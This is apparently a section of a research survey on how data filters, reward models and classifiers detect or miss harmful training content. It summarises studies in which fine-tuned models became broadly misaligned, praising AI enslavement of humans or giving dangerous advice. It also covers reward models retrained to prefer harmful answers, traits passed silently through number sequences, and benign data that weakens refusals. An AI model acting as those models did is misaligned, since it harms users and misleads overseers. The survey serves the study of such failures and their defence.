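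Several methods from 2026 define quality more narrowly. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model to score answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (addresses the query without "extraneous, vague, or repetitive content"). *RubricHub* (2026) writes a separate rubric for each question and keeps the candidate answer that earns the most points. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects mathematics problems that a small model failed in four attempts but a stronger one solved at least once in five, and then checks the final answers. These mathematics problems carry few values for a filter to detect.

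| Method | What earns a high score | Place of harm |
|---|---|---|
| *AlpaGasus* | Accuracy | Not mentioned |
| *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, detail | Not mentioned |
| *Fixing It in Post*, first recipe | Clear instruction, high reward or rating | Separate label, unused |
| *FineInstructions* | Relevance and concision | Absent from the descriptions of the lowest and highest scores |
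| *RubricHub* | Criteria written for each question | Depends on the criteria |

Some developers remove harmful text in a separate step. The report on the model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rules that delete harmful content, personal information and endlessly repetitive answers from the fine-tuning data.

An accuracy criterion catches some harmful answers even if it doesn't refer to harm. If a user asked what happened in a genocide and the answer was the denial essay, a judge that knew the history should give it a low score. But accuracy doesn't help when the request itself is harmful. If a user asked for an email that would trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, a convincing one would be relevant, detailed and exactly what the user wanted, so a judge that followed the six criteria literally would rate it highly.

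Tests of the finished model can have the same gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares models trained on different data selections by having a judge rate their answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A selection that made a model more willing to write the fraudulent email could do well on such a test.

Djuhera and colleagues report that their safety labels had a negligible correlation with the quality measures. This looks like direct evidence that quality scores ignore harm, but nearly all their data was safe (97% of Tulu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk), which limits how large the correlation could be. If a share *p* of examples is unsafe and their average score is *d* standard deviations lower, the size of the correlation is

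$$|\rho| = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

A gap of a full standard deviation would produce a correlation of only 0.17 for Tulu 3 and 0.10 for SmolTalk. A filter could therefore penalise unsafe answers noticeably and still produce a correlation that looks negligible.

### Length, layout and tone

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested a very simple method, choosing the longest answers. The table shows the MT-Bench scores, out of 10, of models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples chosen in different ways from either a stronger or a weaker pool of data.

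| Selection | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Learned quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Counting words worked almost as well as the learned score in the weaker pool, but the learned score did clearly better in the stronger one, so it must measure something besides length.

*OpenDataArena* (2025) also found that length is a good predictor. It fine-tuned models on more than 120 datasets and compared the results with many measures of the data. Answer length was the strongest positive signal, especially in mathematics and science, though shorter answers tended to be better for code. The project holds that a dataset shows its value "solely by its ability to concretely improve a model's capabilities", which it measures with benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning.

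Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted two instruction collections by four measures, divided each ordering into three parts and fine-tuned two models on every part. They gave each part the same number of tokens so that long answers would not have an advantage just from supplying more text. The ratio of answer length to prompt length predicted the models' perplexity most consistently. It remained useful after the team removed the examples whose answers were closest in meaning to their prompts, whereas part of the apparent value of closeness in meaning came from examples with long answers. The differences in judge scores were much less clear. The team cautions that selecting by the length ratio could discard short answers that are correct and useful.

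Preferring long answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model learns more from a worked solution than from a single letter, but it is a mistake when the extra length adds nothing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested judges for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time, which suggests that stronger judges are much harder to fool in this way.

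Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that both human and automatic judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Such judges could rate the correct but badly written advice about burns below fluent advice to put butter on them. The automatic judges are now several generations old, and the finding may not hold for current ones.

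### Fluent answers that do harm

Poorly chosen fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject the data covers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned; for example, it praised the enslavement of humans by AI. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment".

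In one control, they kept the flawed code but changed the apparent intent behind it by having the user ask for insecure code to use in a security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The answers in the two datasets were the same, so a filter that scored only the answers could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Later experiments replaced the code with ordinary prose. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

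*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar rate for a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,000 financial questions with subtly risky answers, such as advice to put an emergency fund into volatile assets. Two separate judges score the trained model's answers, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence, so the researchers measure values separately from form. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

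*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, varied the share of incorrect code in a training mix. As the share grew, the model began to write vulnerable code before it began to misbehave more broadly. A filter that removed most of the incorrect code might therefore prevent the broader misbehavior. Further training on secure code reversed much of the damage.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many examples in the datasets of Betley, Turner and their colleagues would pass a quality scorer like the one in *AlpaGasus*. Many of the answers are fluent, on topic and detailed. The scorer might still reject bad medical advice as inaccurate, but insecure code that runs correctly could be harder for it to penalize.

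### Reward models and bad advice

The closest study to that experiment uses new data of the same kind. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) used language models to write sound and harmful answers of similar length to the same questions in eight areas, including medicine, finance, law and home repairs. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. Both answers correctly identify the likely cause, but the sound one tells the parent to have a doctor see the child that day, while the harmful one plays down the need for medical attention.

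Two widely available reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, gave the sound answer the higher score in all 799 test pairs. The pairs held form and subject roughly constant, so this is close to the comparison of *s(f, t, v₁)* with *s(f, t, v₂)* that is missing from research on pretraining filters. The harmful answers contained slightly more hedging, so the reward models were not simply penalising an overconfident tone. On another 800 pairs, built around the eight questions from *Emergent Misalignment*, they gave the harmful answer the higher score about 1% of the time or less.

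The gap between harmful and sound answers was also large. The published measurements imply average scores of about −7 for harmful answers and +30 for sound ones with the Llama-based model, and about −3 and +18 with the Qwen-based model. A cut-off near zero would fall between the averages for both models, though Puri and Prakash did not test one.

A cut-off is harder to apply than a paired comparison because it compares answers to different questions. Polished bad advice might score below good advice on the same question but above a terse, correct answer to another. The Llama-based model's scores rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.34 on preference pairs). Djuhera and colleagues' Δ*r* would avoid part of this problem because it compares each answer with a reference answer to the same question. If the reference is sound and their reward model behaves like the two tested here, fluent bad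 advice should get a strongly negative score.

These results may not extend to other kinds of harm. Puri and Prakash asked for advice that anyone who knew the topic would see was wrong, so a reward model could penalise it for inaccuracy alone. The fraudulent email is accurate in every relevant sense, and it harms someone other than the user. Some more general evidence on safety comes from RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. The two models were right on 96% and 94% of its safety questions.

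Much of this ability appears to come from training on preferences. Puri and Prakash also measured the average probability per token that the language models used to build the reward models gave to each answer. The harmful answer scored higher in 25% of pairs for Llama and 22% for Qwen, so a score based on how predictable an answer is would be a much poorer guide to harm than the reward models.

Further preference training can reverse what a reward model has learned to prefer. After training on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the harmful one was labelled as better, the Llama-based reward model preferred harmful answers in 88% of the test pairs, including most of those on subjects it had not been trained on. After training on financial pairs, it did so in 98%. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to between 78.5% and 79.0%, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's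 77.9%. A developer who downloaded such a reward model to filter data could therefore see nothing alarming in its overall benchmark score.

Even training on a harmless preference, such as one for politeness, can make a reward model worse at recognising dangerous advice. In Puri and Prakash's control experiment, both answers in each training pair gave sound medical advice, and the more polite one was labelled as better. The retrained Llama-based model then preferred harmful answers in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones. When they updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the figures were 19% and 40%. The polite answers were also longer, more hedged and often less specific, so politeness may not be the only cause.

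The same harmful answers had a smaller effect on ordinary language models. The Llama and Qwen models gave misaligned answers to between 1.2% and 8% of general questions after being fine-tuned to imitate 1,000 of the harmful answers. Other studies found rates of about 40%, but with different models, amounts of data and questions.

### Harmless text that changes a model

In the cases so far, a careful enough reader could in principle have spotted the harm in the training data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) studied harmless instructions to find which ones most weaken a model's refusals. Maini and colleagues' mathematics problems also had this effect.

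In one study, researchers searched ordinary instruction collections for examples whose effect on the model resembled that of known harmful examples and differed from that of safe ones. They measured this by comparing either the model's internal representations or its gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's parameters. After fine-tuning on 100 of the selected examples, a chat model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 20% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

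Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. Compliant answers to harmful requests are often step-by-step lists too, which may be why the model represents the two similarly. The selected lists and questions endorse nothing harmful and their writers meant no harm, so a filter that judged stance and intent perfectly would keep them all.

A filter can instead look at the model that will learn from the data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed one way to do this in *Persona Vectors*. For a trait such as sycophancy, they have a model write answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The difference between the average internal activity in the two cases gives a direction *v* for the trait. To assess a dataset of *n* questions *xᵢ* and answers *yᵢ*, they calculate

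$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where *a* is the model's average activity while it processes an answer, and *y′ᵢ* is the answer the model would have given by itself. A large positive value means that the dataset shows more of the trait than the model's usual answers do. It predicted how far fine-tuning would shift the model towards evil, sycophantic or fabricated answers. The method also found problematic examples that a language model judge had missed.

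Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on a larger scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They fine-tuned four models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the text of example answers worked considerably better, and the best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45. Even the best predictions were far from complete, but the results suggest that a dataset's stated purpose is a poor guide to its side effects. The paper cites earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

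Side effects also depend on the model's state before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme case. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

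Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of general questions, even though the team had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A teacher's code and written reasoning could pass on traits in the same way.

A short derivation shows how this is possible. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that training has shifted the teacher's by a small amount *u*. Let *J* be the matrix that relates small changes in the parameters to changes in the outputs on some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Ju*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

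$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}Ju, \qquad u\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\lVert Ju\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where *η* is a positive step size. The student never moves against the teacher's change, and it usually moves partly along it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument requires the same starting parameters, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

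A scorer that only reads text can't be expected to detect a love of owls or a taste for cruelty in a list of random-looking numbers. A developer could reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each answer and avoiding answers from untrusted models related to the one being trained, but such records are often incomplete. The *OpenDataArena* team pieced together the origins of 70 leading fine-tuning datasets from papers, web pages and scattered documentation, and found a network of 411 datasets with 941 links between them.

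## Filters designed to detect harm, intent or values

A filter that responds to stance needs labels that separate texts on the same subject by what they endorse. It must process enough of a page to connect a quotation with the writer's comment on it, and it needs enough knowledge of the world to recognise the denial essay as false. It must also raise very few false alarms, because most web pages are harmless.

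### Separating promotion from discussion

The labels that Mendu and colleagues use meet the first requirement because they separate toxic pages, which promote a harm, from topical pages, which only discuss it.

To build a test set, they had GPT-4o screen a million Common Crawl pages for even a remote connection to one of the harms, which left about 50,000 candidates. They drew a sample balanced by topic and added unrelated pages. Two in-house experts then labelled all 491 pages independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

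The team wrote a labelling prompt for GPT-4o with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and revised it repeatedly to improve its results on expert-labelled pages. They then labelled 253,000 pages with the prompt and used those labels to train HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter model small enough to run on a whole corpus.

The table shows how well each detector identifies toxic pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the detector flags.

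| Kind of harm | Prompt, precision | Prompt, recall | HarmFormer, precision | HarmFormer, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 73% | 61% | 59% | 44% |
| Ideological harm | 80% | 57% | 64% | 57% |
| Sexual | 89% | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 59% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Any | 87% | 79% | 88% | 81% |

The prompt was scored against the experts' labels, but HarmFormer was scored against the prompt's, so the errors can add up. The prompt finds 57% of the pages that the experts marked as ideologically harmful, and HarmFormer finds 57% of those that the prompt marks. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, HarmFormer finds about a third of the pages the experts would mark in this category, which includes the denial essay. For sexual content, the same calculation gives about three-quarters.

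Most of HarmFormer's false alarms are pages that report someone else's hateful words or violent acts without approving of them. The team also blames such pages for the prompt's weak results on hate and violence. The detectors therefore often fail to make the distinction they were designed for. Length could make the court ruling even harder to classify, because HarmFormer processes at most 1,024 tokens and the judge's condemnation may come later.

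Still, the prompt clearly outperformed Perspective API, which had 80% precision and 51% recall on the same test. Much of the improvement depends on the model that applies the definitions. With the same prompt, recall fell to 55% for Gemini 2 Flash, 23% for Gemma 2 and 3% for a version of DeepSeek's R1. The team had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

The test may also be too easy. The broad first screen selected about 5% of pages, but the final prompt labelled 4.1% of a million Common Crawl pages toxic and 3.4% topical. Unless these groups overlap substantially, the first screen missed pages that the final prompt would have flagged, and those may be the harder cases.

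### A safety scale and its distilled classifier

The 0–5 safety scale of Maini and colleagues combines a text's stance, subject and wording in a single score, although the scoring prompt instructs the language model to consider context and tone. The model also gives a brief reason for each score.

To score text in bulk, the team fine-tuned embedding models on about 30,000 FineWeb pages and 9,000 more hostile texts from 4chan, Jigsaw's comments and a collection of machine-written hate speech. Most FineWeb pages are at level 0, so a classifier could do well by always predicting 0. For the larger models, the team therefore gave errors on texts above level 0 a hundred times the weight. If a text has a probability *p* of being above level 0, an ideal classifier trained this way would output

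$$p' = \frac{100p}{100p + (1 - p)}$$

A text with a 1% chance of being above level 0 would get a value of about 50%. This weighting helps the classifier find unsafe text, but it also produces many false alarms.

The next table compares several detectors with GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Llama Guard is a model built to check chatbot conversations.

| Detector | Recall, level 1 and above | Recall, level 3 and above |
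|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with the scoring prompt | 89% | 52% |
| Larger embedding classifier, released publicly | 89% | 66% |
| Higher score from Qwen and a smaller embedding classifier | 95% | 75% |

Maini's team used the higher of the two detectors' scores for their own data because they cared most about keeping unsafe text out of the safe set. This finds more unsafe text but also keeps both detectors' false alarms, and the team published no precision figures. They split long texts into chunks and kept the highest chunk score, so two quoted paragraphs of the manifesto could determine the score of an entire court ruling.

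Some of the language models tested made strange mistakes. An article about robotic sunglasses opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire, and Llama 3.1 8B gave the article a 4 for suggesting self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". A small Qwen model gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

### Precision when severe harm is rare

Minder and colleagues audited the publicly released classifier on the Dolma 3 mix by having Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate 975 documents that the classifier had placed at level 5, the most severe. Opus confirmed that rating for only 2.7%, about 26 documents, and rated 61% benign (level 0 or 1). Typical false alarms included records of who owns a web domain, lists of piracy keywords and search-engine spam.

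This audit relies on another model's judgment, and it counts a document that Claude moved from 5 to 4 as unconfirmed even though the document may be harmful. But a 61% share of benign documents is too large to be explained by disagreements between neighbouring levels.

A detector can have such low precision even if it rarely makes a mistake. If *π* is the share of severe documents in a corpus, *R* is the detector's recall and *F* is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags, then

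$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The classifier placed 1.0% of documents at level 5, flagging 10,000 in every million as severe. Of those 10,000, about 270 are actually severe and 6,100 are benign. *F* is therefore just under 1%, so the classifier keeps 99% of non-severe documents out of level 5. False alarms still outnumber correct flags because so many of the documents are harmless.

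The audit also covered 1,000 documents at levels 3 and 4, and Claude moved three of them up to level 5. If that rate holds for all documents at those levels, they add about 110 severe documents per million, for a total of about 380. The classifier's level 5 would then contain roughly 71% of the severe documents, not counting any it placed below level 3. The table shows how the same detector would perform in corpora with different amounts of severe harm.

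| Share of severe documents | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.038% (estimate from the audit) | 2.7% |

Precision measured on a test set rich in harmful text is therefore a poor guide to precision on the web. Up to a third of the pages in the test set from Mendu's team are toxic, and their results imply that the prompt wrongly flags about 6% of the non-toxic ones. This error rate must be lower on ordinary pages, because the prompt labelled only 2.1% of C4 toxic in total, but nobody has measured it.

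A second check could improve precision. Suppose a stronger model re-rated only the 10,000 flagged documents, recognised 90% of the severe ones and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others. It would confirm 243 severe documents and 97 others, a precision of 71%. It could not recover severe documents the first classifier had missed.

### Classifiers for human values

Other classifiers try to identify the values a text appeals to. Many use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as broad goals that guide people's choices. The refined version of his theory has 19 values, including achievement, personal security and concern for nature.

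Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested a classifier that detects human values on 14,569 expert-labelled sentences from news articles and party manifestos. For example, a sentence about loud underwater noise harming marine animals appeals to concern for nature. The classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and the sentence is labelled with the values whose probabilities pass a threshold.

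The threshold largely determines how common the values appear to be. At the default of 0.5, the classifier undercounted mentions of values by 39%. With a threshold chosen to maximise macro-F1, the usual benchmark score, it overcounted them by 28%. When thresholds were set so that the classifier assigned each value as often as the experts did, the total came within 1% of theirs, but totals for single languages were still off by 16.5% on average.

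An audit needs only a correct total, so missed and false labels can cancel out, but a filter has to be right about each document. The macro-F1 was only about 0.34 out of 1 even when the total was almost exactly right.

Classifier errors also distort comparisons. If a detector has the same recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F* in two groups of texts, the difference it measures is on average

$$\hat\Delta = (R - F)\,\Delta$$

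where Δ is the true difference. This affects attempts to measure whether quality filters remove harm. Suppose a quality filter halves the harmful share of a corpus from 3% to 1.5%, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detector would report a drop from 5.3% to 4.2%, so the ratio *C* would appear to be 0.78 instead of 0.5.

If a detector's false-alarm rate differs between groups of text, it can lead us to overestimate or underestimate the difference between them. The classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences as expressing concern for other people's welfare, but only 2.8% of news sentences. Similarly, a quality filter that kept more news reports about violence could appear to increase harmful content if the detector misclassified those reports as promoting violence.

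Yeste and Rosso recommend labelling some documents from each group by hand and using those labels to correct the classifier's estimate. About 20 documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts for the clearest differences. Severe harm would need far larger samples, since 20 random web documents would almost never include an example of it.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not select for good values. The experts recorded whether a text presents a value as fulfilled or held back, but the study merged the two labels, as the official benchmark does. A text can also appeal to a value for a cruel purpose. For example, the killer's manifesto might appeal to security, and the denial essay to independent thought.

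### Whose values the labels follow

Detectors learn the judgments of the people and models that label their training data. The 66 annotators who labelled the values data agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.49) before curators reviewed their labels. Each language had its own team, and the share of sentences labelled with at least one value ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. Some of that gap may come from the texts, but Yeste and Rosso also attribute it to the teams' different labelling habits.

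Scoring text on the safety scale also involves political judgments. In its worked example, a writer who wants to overthrow the government because it is corrupt and doesn't care about people gets a 4 for extremist beliefs and illegal activity. A dissident who wrote the same words under a dictatorship could get the same score. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't cover cultural differences, and give the example of advice on head massage, which would offend readers who consider the head sacred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists cultural bias, the many languages of the web and the importance of context among the difficulties of filtering harmful data.

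In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn that systems meant to help people flourish can become paternalistic if they contain hidden value judgments. They want users and communities to choose the goals a system pursues. A pretraining filter makes that difficult, because its developers choose once for everyone who later uses the model.

This objection is strongest against filters that reward a particular idea of a good life, and weaker against a narrow rule about incitement to murder, which people with very different values can accept. Laukkonen's team notes that avoiding harm is easier to justify across different values than promoting a positive ideal. Leaving out a safety score isn't neutral either, because quality filters already favour some groups' writing.

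### Texts written to seem moderate

A writer who wants to deceive can avoid every feature that a detector associates with harm. The low recall for ideological harm suggests that detectors already miss harmful text, even when writers haven't tested their drafts against a public classifier.

Better labels for intent might help. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study on training safety classifiers to take intent into account, used human annotators to label the prompts that classifiers were unsure about. Three classifiers estimated how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and people labelled those with an average estimate between 35% and 65%. This method would miss a polished denial essay that all three classifiers confidently rated harmless. The study is also limited to chatbot prompts, which are usually much shorter than web pages.

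A filter can't always determine a writer's motive from the text. Two people could write identical posts recommending a false cancer cure, one because they believe it works and the other to make money from selling it. A filter can still flag the advice as dangerous, which is often what developers need to know.

### The cost of scoring and the loss of useful text

A small classifier takes little compute to run. Minder's team needed about 579 GPU-hours to score a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens, counting repeated documents only once within each file. At that rate, 36 trillion tokens would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, or less than five days on 160 GPUs. Scoring time depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model that will train on it, so scoring is a smaller share of the total compute for larger models.

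Having a language model process every page takes far more compute. The same team spent about 13,000 GPU-hours generating reflections for 51.4 million documents, roughly a tenth of their corpus. Generating text takes longer than giving a score, but the difference in compute still explains why developers train a small classifier to reproduce a language model's ratings.

*Deep Ignorance* reduces the computation needed for filtering by using two stages. A list of terms such as "pathogen" picks out documents about dangerous biology, and a classifier then scores only those. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. This works well for a subject with its own vocabulary. Denial and incitement appear in ordinary words, so a word list would either miss many cases or send much of the corpus to the second stage.

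Detectors that aim for high recall also discard useful text. Tice and colleagues say their blocklist for text about AI, which favours recall, is probably unsuitable for production training.

Deleting whole documents also removes text that the filter wasn't meant to target. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing medical knowledge. A document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were about medicine. The classifier would also have kept many documents with some medical text, since 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

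Filtering by token could remove the manifesto's two paragraphs and keep the rest of the court ruling. But the model learns that the manifesto is wrong from seeing the quotation together with the judge's condemnation, and this method would remove the quotation.

### Removing, tagging, rewriting and down-weighting

The harm done by false alarms depends on what developers do with flagged pages. Whatever they choose, harmful pages that the detector misses stay in the training data unchanged.

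| Use of the score | Harmful page that the detector flags | Harmless page flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | The model never trains on it | The model loses useful text |
| Tagging | The model learns it with a warning | The model learns a false warning |
| Rewriting | An explanation replaces it | A paraphrase replaces it |
| Down-weighting | It has less influence | It has less influence |

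Removal needs the highest precision. Suppose a harmful document does damage *H* and each other flagged document would do good *U*. If *q* is the detector's precision, removing the flagged documents pays off when

$$qH > (1-q)U, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{U} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

At a precision of 2.7%, filtering is worthwhile only if one severe document would do more than 36 times as much damage as an average false alarm would do good. That may be true of instructions for a weapon, and it is more likely when the false alarms are mostly spam than when they are court rulings and histories.

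Tagging keeps the text in the training data, but the tags have to be reasonably accurate. Maini and colleagues intended their warning marker to appear only in unsafe text. If a detector puts most of its markers on domain records and safety data sheets, the model may learn to avoid those as well. The marker still made their models safer, so tagging can evidently work despite some errors.

Rewriting can preserve facts while changing how a text presents them. When Maini's team first asked a model to summarise sensitive texts, it often left out important details. They got better results when they asked for a teacher's script in which every sentence had to be safe even out of context. Such a script would keep the facts about the manifesto but could remove its original wording, which a model may need in order to recognise similar writing.

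Minder's team added comments instead of replacing the text. Errors in a noisy score do the least harm when it is used this way, because a false alarm only adds a few dozen tokens of reflection to a harmless page. The team therefore accepted low precision in exchange for better coverage.

Down-weighting also limits the harm from mistakes. None of these teams tested a weight that falls gradually as the safety score worsens, but existing pipelines could easily support one. Dolma 3's developers already repeat high-quality documents up to seven times. They could keep just one copy of any document with a poor safety score. A polished denial essay would then no longer be repeated, and a history flagged by mistake would stay in the data.

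### Developers that score both quality and safety

The clearest example is the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and safety, among other properties. They used the labels to filter and combine data, and ran tests on small models to choose the mixture document by document. Their description of the data includes no safety rubric, cut-off or error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether documents with low safety scores were removed or only given less weight.

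Other reports describe safety filtering in less detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for personal data and for sexual or otherwise explicit content, which Beam uses alongside a quality classifier, but leaves detection of individual harms to future work. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, mentions filtering pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", but doesn't explain how the filter identifies them.

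Maini's team propose that every new dataset come with a safety report card showing the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of phrases linked to harm. Such a card would need an audit, because the classifier's raw output would put 1.0% of documents in the Dolma 3 mix at the most severe level, while the re-rated samples suggest about 0.04%.
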